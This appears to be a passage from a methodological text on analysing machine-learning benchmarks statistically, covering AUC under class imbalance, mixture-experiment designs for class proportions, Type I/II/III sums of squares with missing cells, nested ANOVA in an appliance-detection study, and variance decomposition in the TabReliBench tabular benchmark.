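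AUC also becomes noisier when one class is rare, because it then depends on few examples of that class. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random guesses at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99, with 100 runs each. AUC averaged 0.5 at every ratio, but at the extremes a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance. AUC can therefore have an imbalance coefficient of zero even when its variance differs greatly across class ratios, which violates the equal-variance assumption behind the coefficient's standard error.

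A factor's significance for accuracy, macro F1, weighted F1 and AUC alike is weaker confirmation than analysts often assume, because all four are computed from the same predictions on the same test items. If the test set contains easy examples, all four rise. Some metrics also match by definition. Weighted F1 equals macro F1 whenever the classes have equal size, and micro F1, which is computed from the pooled counts of all classes, equals accuracy whenever each item has one label. In the invented example, accuracy and weighted F1 both rose with imbalance because easy negatives made up a larger share of the items.

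Hermary and colleagues measured the correlations between four metrics (ROC AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient) over all combinations of success rates on positives and negatives. With 10% to 28% positives, all pairs correlated strongly. With fewer than 6% positives, the correlations weakened, and F1 and ROC AUC had the weakest. Opitz and Burst scored random classifiers on 1,000 datasets with a 95:5 class split and found a correlation of only 0.72 even between the two formulas for macro F1.

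Agreement between metrics is therefore stronger evidence when the metrics could have disagreed. In the breast-cancer study, the number of top patches mattered for both F1 and AUC, although the results for layers and dropout had shown that the two metrics could differ. The effect of top patches is thus unlikely to come only from the choice of classification threshold. It could still come from a peculiarity of the 87 slides in the test set, because both metrics were computed on them.

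## Class proportions set by the experimenter: a coefficient table for AUC

Datasets with skewed classes usually differ from balanced ones in other ways too, so an analyst who collects ready-made datasets cannot easily tell which difference changed the score. An experimenter can instead take one dataset and change only the class shares. Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) did this for a problem with three classes in *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*. They borrowed the design from industrial research on blends, where the ingredient shares always add up to 100%.

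### Seven mixes of three classes

The two datasets, KEGG with 92,472 items and Bone Marrow with 80,253, come from biology. Each item describes how active two genes are together across single cells. The classifier assigns it to one of three classes, each of which makes up a third of the data. From these pools Lian and colleagues drew training sets with seven mixes:

- 98% of one class and 1% of each of the others (three mixes)
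- 49.5% of each of two classes and 1% of the third (three mixes)
- equal shares (one mix)

The textbook design includes mixes that are 100% one class or 50:50 between two, but the experimenters kept at least 1% of every class because leaving one out is rarely practical. They trained two algorithms on each mix: XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network common in image recognition. Seven mixes, two algorithms and two datasets gave 28 combinations, and each was run three times, for 84 runs in total. Each training set was 10% of the size of the full dataset, and each test set was 25%.

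They repeated the analysis for three kinds of test set. If the training set had 1%, 1% and 98% of the three classes, the test shares were:

| Test scenario | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Consistent | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Reverse | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |

Each run gave one ROC AUC for each of the three classes. The two response variables were the mean of these AUCs and the logarithm of their standard deviation (log SD), which is low when the classifier ranks all three classes about equally well.

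### An equation without an intercept

For one algorithm on one dataset, the standard equation for a mixture experiment is:

mean AUC = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₃x₁x₃ + β₂₃x₂x₃ + error

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the class shares in the training set. The equation has no intercept because the shares always add up to one. With an intercept, many sets of coefficients would fit equally well, as in the two-factor ANOVA equation. The usual remedy is to multiply the intercept by x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which absorbs it into the share coefficients, as shown in *Simplex-lattice designs*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

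The coefficient of a share is therefore not the gain from adding more of that class. It is the predicted score when all the training data come from that class. An invented equation shows the difference:

mean AUC = 0.60x₁ + 0.62x₂ + 0.70x₃ + 0.9x₁x₂ + 0.9x₁x₃ + 0.9x₂x₃

With only class 3, the predicted score is 0.70. With equal shares, the first three terms give the average of the pure scores, 0.64. Each product of two shares is 1/9, so the product terms add 3 × 0.9 ÷ 9 = 0.30, which is the entire benefit of balance, and the total is 0.94.

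The result of testing a share coefficient against zero depends on which AUC value counts as zero. If the analyst subtracted 0.5, the score of a classifier that guesses at random, from every AUC, the share coefficients in the invented equation would become 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20. The product coefficients would stay at 0.9, and their standard errors and p-values would not change.

The overall F test has the same problem. NIST fits the equation to the stretch of yarn spun from three plastics and reports an F of 658, which tests the model against the hypothesis that the yarn does not stretch at all. A more useful test is against the hypothesis that the yarn stretches equally whatever the blend, and the R² and residual on the same page imply an F of about 35 for it.

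Lian and colleagues used the standard equation and added terms for the algorithm and the dataset:

… + z₁(γ₁₁x₁ + γ₁₂x₂ + γ₁₃x₃) + z₂(γ₂₁x₁ + γ₂₂x₂ + γ₂₃x₃) + δz₁z₂

The variable z₁ is 1 for XGBoost and 0 for the CNN, and z₂ is 1 for KEGG and 0 for Bone Marrow. (One passage of the paper reverses the dataset coding, but the signs of the log SD coefficients fit the version given here.) There is no separate coefficient for z₁, because z₁ equals z₁x₁ + z₁x₂ + z₁x₃. The paper averages the three γ₁ coefficients to get an overall effect of the algorithm at equal class proportions.

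### Reading the table row by row

These are the results for mean AUC on balanced test sets. The last column gives the quantity that each row tests against zero.

| Term | Estimate | t | p | Quantity tested against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.440 | 25.4 | < 0.001 | CNN's score on Bone Marrow, all class 1 |
| x₂ | 0.546 | 31.5 | < 0.001 | same, all class 2 |
| x₃ | 0.860 | 49.8 | < 0.001 | same, all class 3 |
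| x₁x₂ | 0.599 | 11.6 | < 0.001 | gain from mixing classes 1 and 2 |
| x₁x₃ | 0.647 | 12.6 | < 0.001 | gain from mixing classes 1 and 3 |
| x₂x₃ | 0.551 | 10.7 | < 0.001 | gain from mixing classes 2 and 3 |
| x₁z₁ | 0.253 | 13.0 | < 0.001 | XGBoost minus CNN on Bone Marrow, all class 1 |
| x₂z₁ | 0.166 | 8.5 | < 0.001 | same, all class 2 |
| x₃z₁ | −0.015 | −0.8 | 0.451 | same, all class 3 |
| x₁z₂ | 0.024 | 1.2 | 0.222 | KEGG minus Bone Marrow for the CNN, all class 1 |
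| x₂z₂ | 0.074 | 3.8 | < 0.001 | same, all class 2 |
| x₃z₂ | −0.119 | −6.1 | < 0.001 | same, all class 3 |
| z₁z₂ | −0.041 | −2.6 | 0.012 | change in XGBoost's lead from Bone Marrow to KEGG |
| z₁ (average) | 0.135 | 11.9 | < 0.001 | XGBoost minus CNN on Bone Marrow, equal shares |
| z₂ (average) | −0.007 | −0.6 | 0.538 | KEGG minus Bone Marrow for the CNN, equal shares |

The first three rows have the largest t values, but their tests are the least interesting because they only show that the mean AUC is above zero. Against 0.5, the t values would be −3.5, 2.6 and 20.8. Lian and colleagues cite the large t value of x₃ as confirmation that class 3 matters most, but comparing the classes gives better evidence. The coefficient of x₃ is 0.31 above that of x₂, and the standard error of the difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors, 0.035, so the t value for the difference is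 at least about 9.

The null hypothesis for the product rows, that a mix scores the average of its pure components, is sensible. All three coefficients are positive. With a 50:50 mix of classes 1 and 2, the product of the shares is 0.25, so the gain over that average is 0.25 × 0.599 = 0.15. With equal shares of all three classes, the three products together add 0.20.

The coefficients are easier to judge after converting them into predicted scores for each algorithm and dataset:

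| | 98% class 1 | 98% class 2 | 98% class 3 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Bone Marrow | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| CNN, KEGG | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost, Bone Marrow | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| XGBoost, KEGG | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Lian and colleagues conclude that balanced training data generally give the best mean AUC. The equation supports this in three of the four rows, but for the CNN on Bone Marrow it predicts a higher AUC with 98% class 3 than with equal shares. Its highest prediction for that model and dataset is 0.89, at about 10% class 1, 16% class 2 and 74% class 3. No run had a mix close to that, because the only design point well inside the triangle of possible mixes is the one with equal shares. NIST advises adding more interior points for predictions there. The equation may also fit poorly at the corners, since its prediction of 0.46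 is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Their second conclusion, that class 3 matters most for accuracy, also holds in three rows, but for XGBoost on KEGG, training mostly on class 2 works better than training mostly on class 3.

The third conclusion is that XGBoost beats the CNN, by 0.135 on Bone Marrow and 0.093 on KEGG. The coefficient gives only the Bone Marrow lead, and the z₁z₂ term accounts for the difference on KEGG. The two algorithms also received different inputs. The CNN got the full matrix for each pair of genes, while XGBoost got only its row sums, column sums and trace (the sum of the diagonal). The coefficient therefore measures the algorithm and the input together.

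The p-value of 0.538 for the dataset has a similar limit, because it applies only to the CNN. Lian and colleagues concluded from it that the choice of dataset does not significantly affect mean AUC. For XGBoost, however, the difference between datasets is −0.007 − 0.041 = −0.048. The design is the same for both algorithms, so the standard error is again 0.011, and t is about −4.3. Coding XGBoost as 0 would therefore have produced a significant dataset coefficient from the same runs.

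For the CNN on Bone Marrow, the printed list of runs includes the mix with 98% class 3 twice and leaves out the one with 98% class 1. The regression probably used the full design, because the standard errors of the three share coefficients are equal, which would not happen if that mix were missing. Readers can refit the equation using the data in the repository that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes.

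### Other test sets and the spread between classes

The coefficient of x₃ is 0.86 on balanced test sets, 1.00 on consistent ones and 0.74 on reversed ones. With three classes, the AUC of class 1 is computed by comparing its items with those of classes 2 and 3 together, so it depends on the mix of those negatives, though not on the ratio of positives to negatives. The pattern in the coefficients would arise if class 3 were easy to tell from the others and classes 1 and 2 were hard to tell apart, since a test set made up mostly of class 3 would then give high AUCs for all three classes.

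For the CNN on Bone Marrow, the equation for consistent test sets predicts a mean AUC of 1.0007 at 98% class 3. This is just above the maximum of 1 because the regression uses raw scores.

For log SD, the tests of the share coefficients against zero are even less useful, because a log SD of zero means a standard deviation of 1, and three AUCs between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.58. The product terms are again more informative. On balanced test sets, they together lower the log SD at equal shares by 1.39, which cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, though only the product of classes 2 and 3 is individually significant.

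XGBoost's effect on log SD is small and uncertain on balanced test sets (+0.42, p = 0.263). On reversed test sets it is +1.42 (p = 0.003), which makes XGBoost's standard deviation about four times the CNN's at equal class shares on Bone Marrow. Lian and colleagues write that the algorithm had no significant effect on log SD in the reverse scenario, but this contradicts their table.

### What setting the factor allows

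Lian and colleagues set the class proportions and then drew the items at random from the same pool. Training sets with different proportions therefore differ only in those proportions and by chance, so a difference in their average scores is an effect of the proportions. The main advantage over observational data is that this experiment supports such causal conclusions.

A class's share can't change while all the others stay fixed, so the effect of changing it depends on which other shares change. For the CNN on Bone Marrow, raising class 3 from 33% to 43% adds 0.034 to the predicted AUC if the ten percentage points come from class 1, and 0.028 if they come from class 2.

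Classes with a smaller share also had fewer examples. Training sets had about 8,000 to 9,200 items, so a 1% share meant 80 to 92 examples. The experiment cannot show whether classifiers did badly because a class was rare or because they saw too few examples of it. With a million training items, a 1% share would be 10,000 examples, and the effect on performance might be much smaller.

The p-values are based on how much scores varied between runs on two gene datasets. They don't measure how much the effect of balance varies between datasets in general, or how other algorithms would behave. The finding about class 3 is especially hard to generalize, because class 3 in another dataset would be a different class.

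*Selecting the Suitable Resampling Strategy for Imbalanced Data Classification Regarding Dataset Properties* (Kraiem, Sánchez-Hernández and Moreno-García, 2021) used observed factors instead of setting them, taking the imbalance, size and class overlap of 40 datasets from many fields as they were. The aim was to find rules for choosing a method of rebalancing the training data, and such rules only need properties that predict which method works. If the imbalanced datasets also have more overlap, a rule based on imbalance may still work, but it doesn't show that imbalance is the cause.

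### Designed experiments since 2025

The closest successor varies the sources of text used to train language models. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) used the same type of equation to reanalyse 512 small models, each trained on a different mix of 17 sources. The response is the model's prediction error on validation text, so lower is better. They tested all 136 product terms as a group by comparing the fit with and without them (F = 6.5, p < 0.001). This group test avoids the meaningless tests of share coefficients against zero.

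The share coefficients were misleading on their own. Corporate emails from Enron had the most favourable coefficient, ahead of web text, but the four largest product terms all included web text and lowered the error. Unlike Lian and colleagues, Mao and Du also checked the equation on 256 mixes they had not used for fitting. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.90 without product terms and 0.94 with them.

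Nawaz, Ahmad and Khan (2025), in *Benchmarking Binary Classifiers Under Class Imbalance Without Rebalancing Techniques*, changed the class balance in 19 real datasets. They kept the whole majority class and cut the minority class in the training data to 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% of its original size. AUC fell for most classifiers, and the drop became severe when less than 25% of the minority class remained.

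This design also ties the rarity of the minority class to its number of examples and to the total dataset size. In small datasets, some levels are identical. The breast cancer dataset has eight minority items, of which six or seven are in each training set, so the 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% levels all leave one minority example. An ANOVA with "percentage kept" as a factor would treat them as four different conditions.

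Changing one dataset property can shift another. In *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues*, Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) plan to cross three levels of class imbalance with three levels of class overlap in datasets of software bugs. Removing minority examples can change how much the classes appear to overlap, so they will remeasure both properties after every change and analyse the measured values instead of the intended ones.

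With simulated data, the experimenter can vary rarity and sample size independently. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, crossed three event rates (3%, 10% and 30% positives) with four training sizes and four shapes of the relationship between patient data and risk. He compared pretrained networks with a penalised logistic regression on calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match true ones. The network TabPFN-3.5 was clearly better than the regression only with 3% positives and 200 patients, so neither rare positives nor a small sample was enough alone. The two designs that tie rarity to sample size could not have shown this.

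He then drew 1,000 more scenarios at random to see whether the results from the 48 grid scenarios carried over. The results agreed in only 12 of the 48 for two of the networks and 15 for the third, even though all the data were simulated.

Results from a single real dataset can fail in the same way. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) tested whether adjusting the classification threshold improves F1. On a credit-card fraud dataset, the adjustment barely changed F1 for random forests, which average many decision trees (−0.002). Across 45 other tasks, random forests gained more from it than any other type of model (+0.101). Thirty of those tasks were synthetic, and the experimenter set their class imbalance, class separation and number of features.

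## An ANOVA with missing combinations: 270 appliance detectors

A benchmark that crosses several factors is often missing some combinations of levels, because they do not exist or fail to run. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (Ombiro, 2026) has this problem. The task is to work out whether a particular appliance is on, using only a home's total power use as recorded by a smart meter. The data come from REFIT, a public set of recordings from 20 British homes, taken about every eight seconds over roughly two years.

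The experiment crossed four factors:

- appliance: fridge, washing machine, dishwasher, kettle or microwave
- model: logistic regression, decision tree, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), support vector machine, random forest, XGBoost or LightGBM
- feature set: basic (current power and hour of day) or engineered (nine more features, mostly statistics over the last two minutes)
- imbalance strategy: none, class weighting (errors on the rare class cost more in training), or one of two methods, SMOTE and ADASYN, that add synthetic examples of the rare class

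That makes 5 × 7 × 2 × 4 = 280 combinations, but only 270 have a score. The ten missing combinations are k-NN with class weighting, for each of the five appliances and two feature sets. k-NN labels an item according to the most similar training items, and it has no built-in way to weight classes.

Each combination has one score, the F1 of the "on" class averaged over five folds. The data are split into five parts, and each part serves once as the test set while the model trains on the other four. The scores range from 0 to 0.570, with a mean of 0.278.

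### Main effects, then interactions

The first ANOVA contained only the four main effects. Ombiro reports shares of variance. Dividing a factor's share by its degrees of freedom, and then by the residual share per degree of freedom, gives an approximate F value.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Share of variance | F (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance | 4 | 37.7% | 61 |
| Feature set | 1 | 13.2% | 85 |
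| Model | 6 | 7.5% | 8 |
| Imbalance strategy | 3 | 2.1% | 4.5 |
| Residual | 255 | 39.5% | |

All four factors have p-values below 0.005. The feature set explains less of the variance than the appliance but has a higher F value, because it uses one degree of freedom and the appliance uses four.

The imbalance strategy seems to matter least, but this table cannot show whether its effect differs between appliances. Any such differences end up in the residual. The second ANOVA therefore added all six two-way interactions, and the explained variance rose from about 60% to 93.9%. The largest interaction, between appliance and imbalance strategy, accounted for 14.0% of the variance, about as much as the feature set (14.3% in this model). The average F1 of the four tree-based models with engineered features shows where it comes from:

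| Appliance | No correction | Class weighting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.330 | 0.550 | +0.220 |
| Washing machine | 0.487 | 0.428 | −0.059 |
| Dishwasher | 0.500 | 0.344 | −0.156 |
| Kettle | 0.537 | 0.412 | −0.125 |
| Microwave | 0.202 | 0.228 | +0.026 |

Class weighting changes the score by more than 0.1 for three of the five appliances, but the average change is −0.019, so a main effect computed from these models would be close to zero. Class weighting helped most for the fridge, which is on about a third of the time and has the least class imbalance.

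Adding the interactions also changed the F values of the main effects, because the residual variance per degree of freedom fell to a quarter of its earlier value. The feature set's F value rose from 85 to about 390, though its share of the variance hardly changed. The interaction between appliance and model accounted for only 1.1% of the variance (F about 1.5, p = 0.07).

Ombiro left k-NN out of the ANOVA with interactions, which therefore covers 240 scores instead of 270. The reason is how ANOVA divides variation among factors when cells have unequal numbers of runs.

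### Sequential, Type II and Type III sums of squares

In an invented benchmark, an analyst scores two models on easy and hard datasets but has more runs for some combinations than for others. The table gives the mean F1 for each combination.

| | Easy datasets | Hard datasets | Mean of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.80 (6 runs) | 0.60 (2 runs) | 0.75 |
| Model Q | 0.70 (2 runs) | 0.60 (2 runs) | 0.65 |

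Every run lies 0.02 from its cell mean. Model P leads model Q by 0.10 on easy datasets and ties with it on hard ones. P's lead in the last column is still 0.10 because three quarters of its runs used easy datasets, compared with half of Q's. Part of the variation could therefore be attributed to either the model or the difficulty, and there are three common ways to assign it.

Sequential (Type I) sums of squares measure how much each term reduces the squared error when terms are added to the equation one at a time. If the model enters first, it gets credit for the whole gap of 0.10 in the last column, but if difficulty enters first, the model gets credit only for what difficulty left unexplained.

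Type II sums of squares adjust each main effect for the other main effects but ignore the interactions that contain it. Here, that means comparing P with Q within each difficulty level and averaging the two gaps, with more weight where there are more data. The weights are 60% for easy datasets and 40% for hard ones, so the average gap is 0.06.

Type III sums of squares adjust each term for all the others, including interactions. If every cell has data, they compare simple averages of the cell means, regardless of how many runs each cell has, so the gap is 0.05.

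| Method | Model | Difficulty | Interaction | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, model first | 26.3% | 63.1% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Sequential, difficulty first | 8.9% | 80.5% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Type II | 8.9% | 63.1% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 83% |
| Type III | 5.9% | 53.2% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 70% |

The same twelve runs give the model a share three times as large when it enters first as when it enters second. If all cells had the same number of runs, the four rows would be identical, as *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data* (Smith and Cribbie, 2014) explains.

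Type II and Type III shares need not add up to 100%, and analysts handle this differently. Ombiro divided each Type II sum of squares by the total of them all, including the residual, so that the shares do. In the invented benchmark, this would raise the model's share from 8.9% to 10.7%. The effect on the appliance study is small because only 10 of the 280 cells are empty. Every available pair of model and strategy occurs once with each appliance and feature set, so appliance and feature set get the same sums of squares whatever order the factors are entered in. Only the split between model and strategy depends on the method.

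Statisticians disagree about which type to use. Smith and Cribbie note that Type III is the most common default in statistical software and that its null hypotheses are easy to state, but they recommend Type II for main effects because it has more statistical power when there is no interaction. Langsrud, in *ANOVA for unbalanced data*, also prefers Type II, partly because Type III compares the full model with one that keeps an interaction but drops a main effect, and such a model is rarely realistic. If the interaction is significant, Smith and Cribbie consider the choice irrelevant, since a main effect then means little and the analyst should interpret the interaction directly. This applies to the imbalance strategies in the appliance study, where a strategy's effect for each appliance is more useful than its average effect, whichever type is used.

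Software defaults can also determine the type of sums of squares without the analyst noticing. According to the course notes *ANOVA Types (I, II, III)*, R's anova() function always returns sequential sums of squares, and Type III results are meaningful only with sum coding.

In the study of prompt templates and decoding settings discussed earlier, Li and colleagues wrote out their full specification, which makes it a useful example for other analysts. It includes four main effects (language model, template, decoding and number of worked examples), the interactions of the language model with each of the other three, and the interactions of the template with decoding and with the number of worked examples. They used Type II sums of squares and divided each by the total, without rescaling.

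They also refitted the ANOVA with Type III sums of squares. The combined share of the three settings fell from 26.6% to 7.7% on ToxiGen and from 22.2% to 12.4% on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The design has one score for every combination of the four factors, so Type II and Type III should agree under sum coding. The difference probably comes from how the factors were coded, which the published formula does not specify. Under reference coding, Type III tests a factor's effect only at the reference level of the others. The model's own share is the same under both types, as it would be if the software had compared the settings for the reference model alone. The drop therefore probably reflects a coding choice, and it is weak evidence that the original shares are unreliable.

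### What an empty cell does to the estimates

If the invented benchmark had no runs of model Q on hard datasets, the main-effects equation would still predict a mean score for that empty cell. It would subtract the 0.20 that P loses on hard datasets from Q's score on easy ones, 0.70, and predict 0.50, when the true mean is 0.60. The estimated lead of P over Q would be 0.10, the lead on easy datasets, instead of 0.06 or 0.05.

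With an interaction in the equation, the data can't give an answer, because there are no runs of Q on hard datasets to show whether Q loses more or less there than P does. Some programs drop the interaction coefficient, and others test a different hypothesis. SAS describes these hypotheses in *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* (2015), a chapter of its software manual, and warns that the Type III hypothesis for a design with missing cells usually differs from the one for the complete design. A course handout from the University of Toronto calls Type III inappropriate for designs with missing cells. *Empty Cells* in SAS for Linear Models says that no program offers a single best solution for every case. LaMotte (2024), in *Essential Properties of Type III\* Methods*, writes that nobody has established the basic properties of these methods, including how empty cells affect them, although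 many people think they are known.

The main-effects model could keep all 270 scores because it assumes that class weighting would change k-NN's F1 by as much as it changes the other models' on average. Adding an interaction between model and strategy removes that assumption, and the data contain no information about k-NN with class weights. Without k-NN, the remaining six models form a complete design of 6 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 240 cells, so all types of sums of squares agree and each interaction has its usual meaning. Ombiro could instead have kept k-NN and dropped class weighting, but that would have removed 60 scores instead of 30, and class weighting had the best average of the strategies.

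The two ANOVAs cover different sets of models, so a small change in a factor's share of the variance, such as the feature set's rise from 13.2% to 14.3%, may come from the missing k-NN scores. The conclusions about interactions also do not apply to k-NN.

Simple averages have the same problem to a lesser degree. Across the other six models, mean F1 is 0.305 with class weighting, 0.275 over all four strategies, and 0.265 over the three strategies other than class weighting. A table of raw model means would therefore put k-NN at a disadvantage of about 0.01, because its mean leaves out the best strategy. This is small compared with the differences between models here, but it would grow if the missing strategy had a larger effect.

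### Houses nested within appliances

The five folds mixed readings from all houses, so the models were tested on houses they had trained on. Ombiro repeated the experiment with three or four houses in each test fold, none of which the models had trained on. For the best configurations, the average F1, weighted by how many "on" readings each appliance has, fell from 0.548 to 0.447.

The variance shares also changed. Across all 270 configurations, the model's share fell from 7.5% to 3.6%, and the imbalance strategy's share rose from 2.1% to 9.1%. The shares of the appliance (33.7%) and feature set (13.1%) changed much less. A plausible explanation for the imbalance strategy's larger share is that models trained without correction learn how often people in the training houses use each appliance, which helps only in those houses. Among the six models that support all four strategies, the relative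 gain from class weighting over no correction rose from 32% to 69%. Variance shares therefore depend on the test procedure as well as on the factors.

A further analysis used the individual fold scores instead of their averages, for the best engineered-feature configuration of each model on each appliance. Five appliances, seven models and five folds give 175 scores. The equation is:

F1 = general level + appliance + house group within appliance + model + error

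A house group is the set of houses in one test fold. The groups are nested within appliances, meaning that each group belongs to only one appliance. The houses were divided separately for each appliance, so group 1 for the kettle has no particular connection with group 1 for the fridge, and estimating a general "group 1 effect" would make no sense.

The order of entry matters because house groups are nested within appliances. Each group belongs to only one appliance, so if house group entered first, appliance would have no variance left to explain. Ombiro therefore used sequential (Type I) sums of squares and entered appliance, then house group, then model. SAS lists nested models entered in the proper order among the cases where Type I is appropriate.

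| Source | Degrees of freedom | Share of variance | Share per degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance | 4 | 52.8% | 13.2 |
| House group within appliance | 20 | 27.3% | 1.37 |
| Model | 6 | 4.6% | 0.77 |
| Residual | 144 | 15.3% | 0.11 |

The choice of test houses accounts for about six times as much variance as the choice of model. House groups have more degrees of freedom, which inflates their share, but correcting for noise with omega squared only changes the shares to about 25% for houses and 4% for models.

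Nesting also affects the choice of denominator in an F test. To test whether appliances differ in general, the mean square for house groups is a better denominator than the residual, because it reflects how much scores vary from one group of houses to another. The residual only measures how much models vary within a house group. Dividing the appliance mean square by the residual gives F = 124, while dividing it by the mean square for house groups gives F = 9.7. The smaller value is still strong evidence that appliances differ.

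Testing the models against the residual gives an F of about 7 and a p-value below 0.001. Ombiro also ran a Friedman test, which ranks the models within each appliance and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would allow, and got p = 0.57. The Friedman test has little power with only five appliances, but the difference between the two results shows how much the p-value depends on whether one counts 175 fold scores or five appliances.

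### Failed checks and descriptive p-values

Ombiro checked the ANOVA's assumptions and found that they did not hold. The Shapiro-Wilk test for normally distributed residuals gave p = 0.003, and Levene's test for equal variance across appliances gave p < 0.001. The unequal variance is not surprising, since F1 never exceeded 0.324 for the microwave but ranged from 0 to 0.570 for the kettle. The configurations also share data, so their errors are not independent.

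The response was to keep the ANOVA, treat its p-values as descriptive and add a rank-based analysis as a check. Such analyses usually replace each score with its position in the ordering from lowest to highest, which limits the influence of outliers and skewed residuals. The shares barely changed:

| Source | F1 scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Feature set | 13.2% | 12.9% |
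| Model | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Imbalance strategy | 2.1% | 2.3% |

This is good evidence that the shape of the distribution did not determine the shares. It doesn't address the dependence between scores that comes from shared data, because ranking the scores leaves them just as dependent. The repeats on three other random divisions of the houses, run for the four fastest models, are more useful for that problem. Over the four divisions, the model's share was 4.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the strategy's was 10.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The order of the two shares is therefore stable across divisions, although all four divisions use the same 20 houses.

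People may call p-values descriptive and still use them as tests. Ombiro concludes from p = 0.07 for the interaction between appliance and model that the ranking of the models depends little on the appliance. The interaction's share of 1.1% is better evidence for that than a large p-value, and would have been enough on its own.

Weihrauch and colleagues went further in their study of GPT-5 and microscope slides, ranking the factors by omega squared and running no significance tests, because the configurations shared slides and some model outputs. Their 72 configurations crossed four patch sizes, three magnifications, three numbers of patches and two inference modes. The model either saw all patches of a slide together or judged each patch separately, in which case the slide received the majority answer.

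The first ANOVA covered 20 slides or questions from each of five benchmarks. With 20 items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The researchers carried forward only the advantage of showing all patches together, because it was the largest and most consistent result. On the full set of 934 questions, this mode scored highest on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 12.5 points.

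Then they ran a second ANOVA on the other three factors and used the results to choose a single configuration with larger patches and lower magnification. This configuration improved accuracy over the usual settings on a separate set of 185 slides for all three language models they tested, by 3.8, 7.2 and 23.4 points.

Without significance tests, the analysis has no formal limit on false positives, and a reader cannot tell from a small omega squared whether the number of patches has a weak effect or none. The shares of variance still describe the configurations tested, because splitting the sum of squares in a balanced design is arithmetic and does not require independent errors. This is less true of omega squared than of eta squared, because omega squared subtracts a noise estimate based on the residual. When all configurations share the same slides, the residual does not include the variation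 that new slides would add, so a factor could have a large omega squared because of a few unusual slides.

In the second ANOVA, the residual was 12% for the benchmark on identifying organs and 80% for the one on grading prostate cancer. The 80% suggests that the differences between configurations were mostly noise or higher-order interactions, with little systematic effect of patch size, magnification or number of patches. Weihrauch and colleagues attribute it to variability intrinsic to the task, but the configurations shared slides and the ANOVA used one accuracy per configuration, so slides that were hard for every configuration lowered all the accuracies together and added nothing to the variance.

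## How much of the variation belongs to the dataset: TabReliBench

When the dataset is a factor in an ANOVA, its sum of squares includes any difficulty that all models share and is often the largest in the table. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 160 classification datasets and on 81 regression datasets, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class.

Most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained for tabular data. Such a model takes a new dataset's training rows as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. Eleven of these models can classify, and nine of those can also do regression. Zhao and colleagues also ran five classical configurations: BART, which adds up many small decision trees, and fixed and tuned versions of XGBoost and of the neural network RealMLP.

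TabReliBench starts from the 51 datasets of an existing benchmark, TabArena, and adds others from the public repository OpenML. Each dataset has five train-test splits of up to 10,000 rows, half for training and half for testing. Every model is run on the same splits, and its score on a dataset is the average of the five, so each dataset counts once. Using more splits of TabArena's 51 datasets instead would have made each score more precise but added no information about how scores vary over other datasets.

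### Why the three shares add up

Let Aᵢⱼ be the average score of model j on dataset i. The decomposition is:

Aᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

μ is the grand mean of all scores. The dataset effect aᵢ is the dataset's mean minus μ, the model effect bⱼ is the model's mean minus μ, and the interaction cᵢⱼ is what remains of the score after subtracting μ, aᵢ and bⱼ.

Squaring Aᵢⱼ − μ gives the squares of the three effects and three cross products. Over the whole table, each cross product adds up to zero:

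- aᵢbⱼ: the total is the sum of all aᵢ times the sum of all bⱼ, and both sums are zero because the effects are deviations from a mean.
- aᵢcᵢⱼ: within one dataset aᵢ is constant, and the cᵢⱼ add up to zero because aᵢ already contains the dataset's average deviation.
- bⱼcᵢⱼ: the same argument applies within each model.

With D datasets and M models, only the squares remain:

total sum of squares = M × (sum of aᵢ²) + D × (sum of bⱼ²) + (sum of cᵢⱼ²)

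Dividing each term by the total gives its eta squared. The terms add up exactly to the total because every cell has a score. If a better-than-average model had no score on one dataset, the other models' interactions on that dataset would no longer add up to zero, and the sums of squares would overlap, as in any unbalanced design. Two of the nine regression models give only point predictions, so Zhao and colleagues left them out of the decompositions for metrics that need a full predicted distribution.

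### Prediction and calibration

The interaction between model and dataset accounts for 2.3% of the variation in accuracy among the eleven foundation models, and 1.6% of the variation in Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the true class. Almost all the rest comes from the dataset, because the models' averages are close together. The models' median accuracies over the 160 datasets lie between 0.890 and 0.905, while a typical model's accuracy on the middle half of the datasets ranges from about 0.78 to 0.97. These spreads suggest that the model accounts for well under 1% of the variation in accuracy and the dataset for about 97%.

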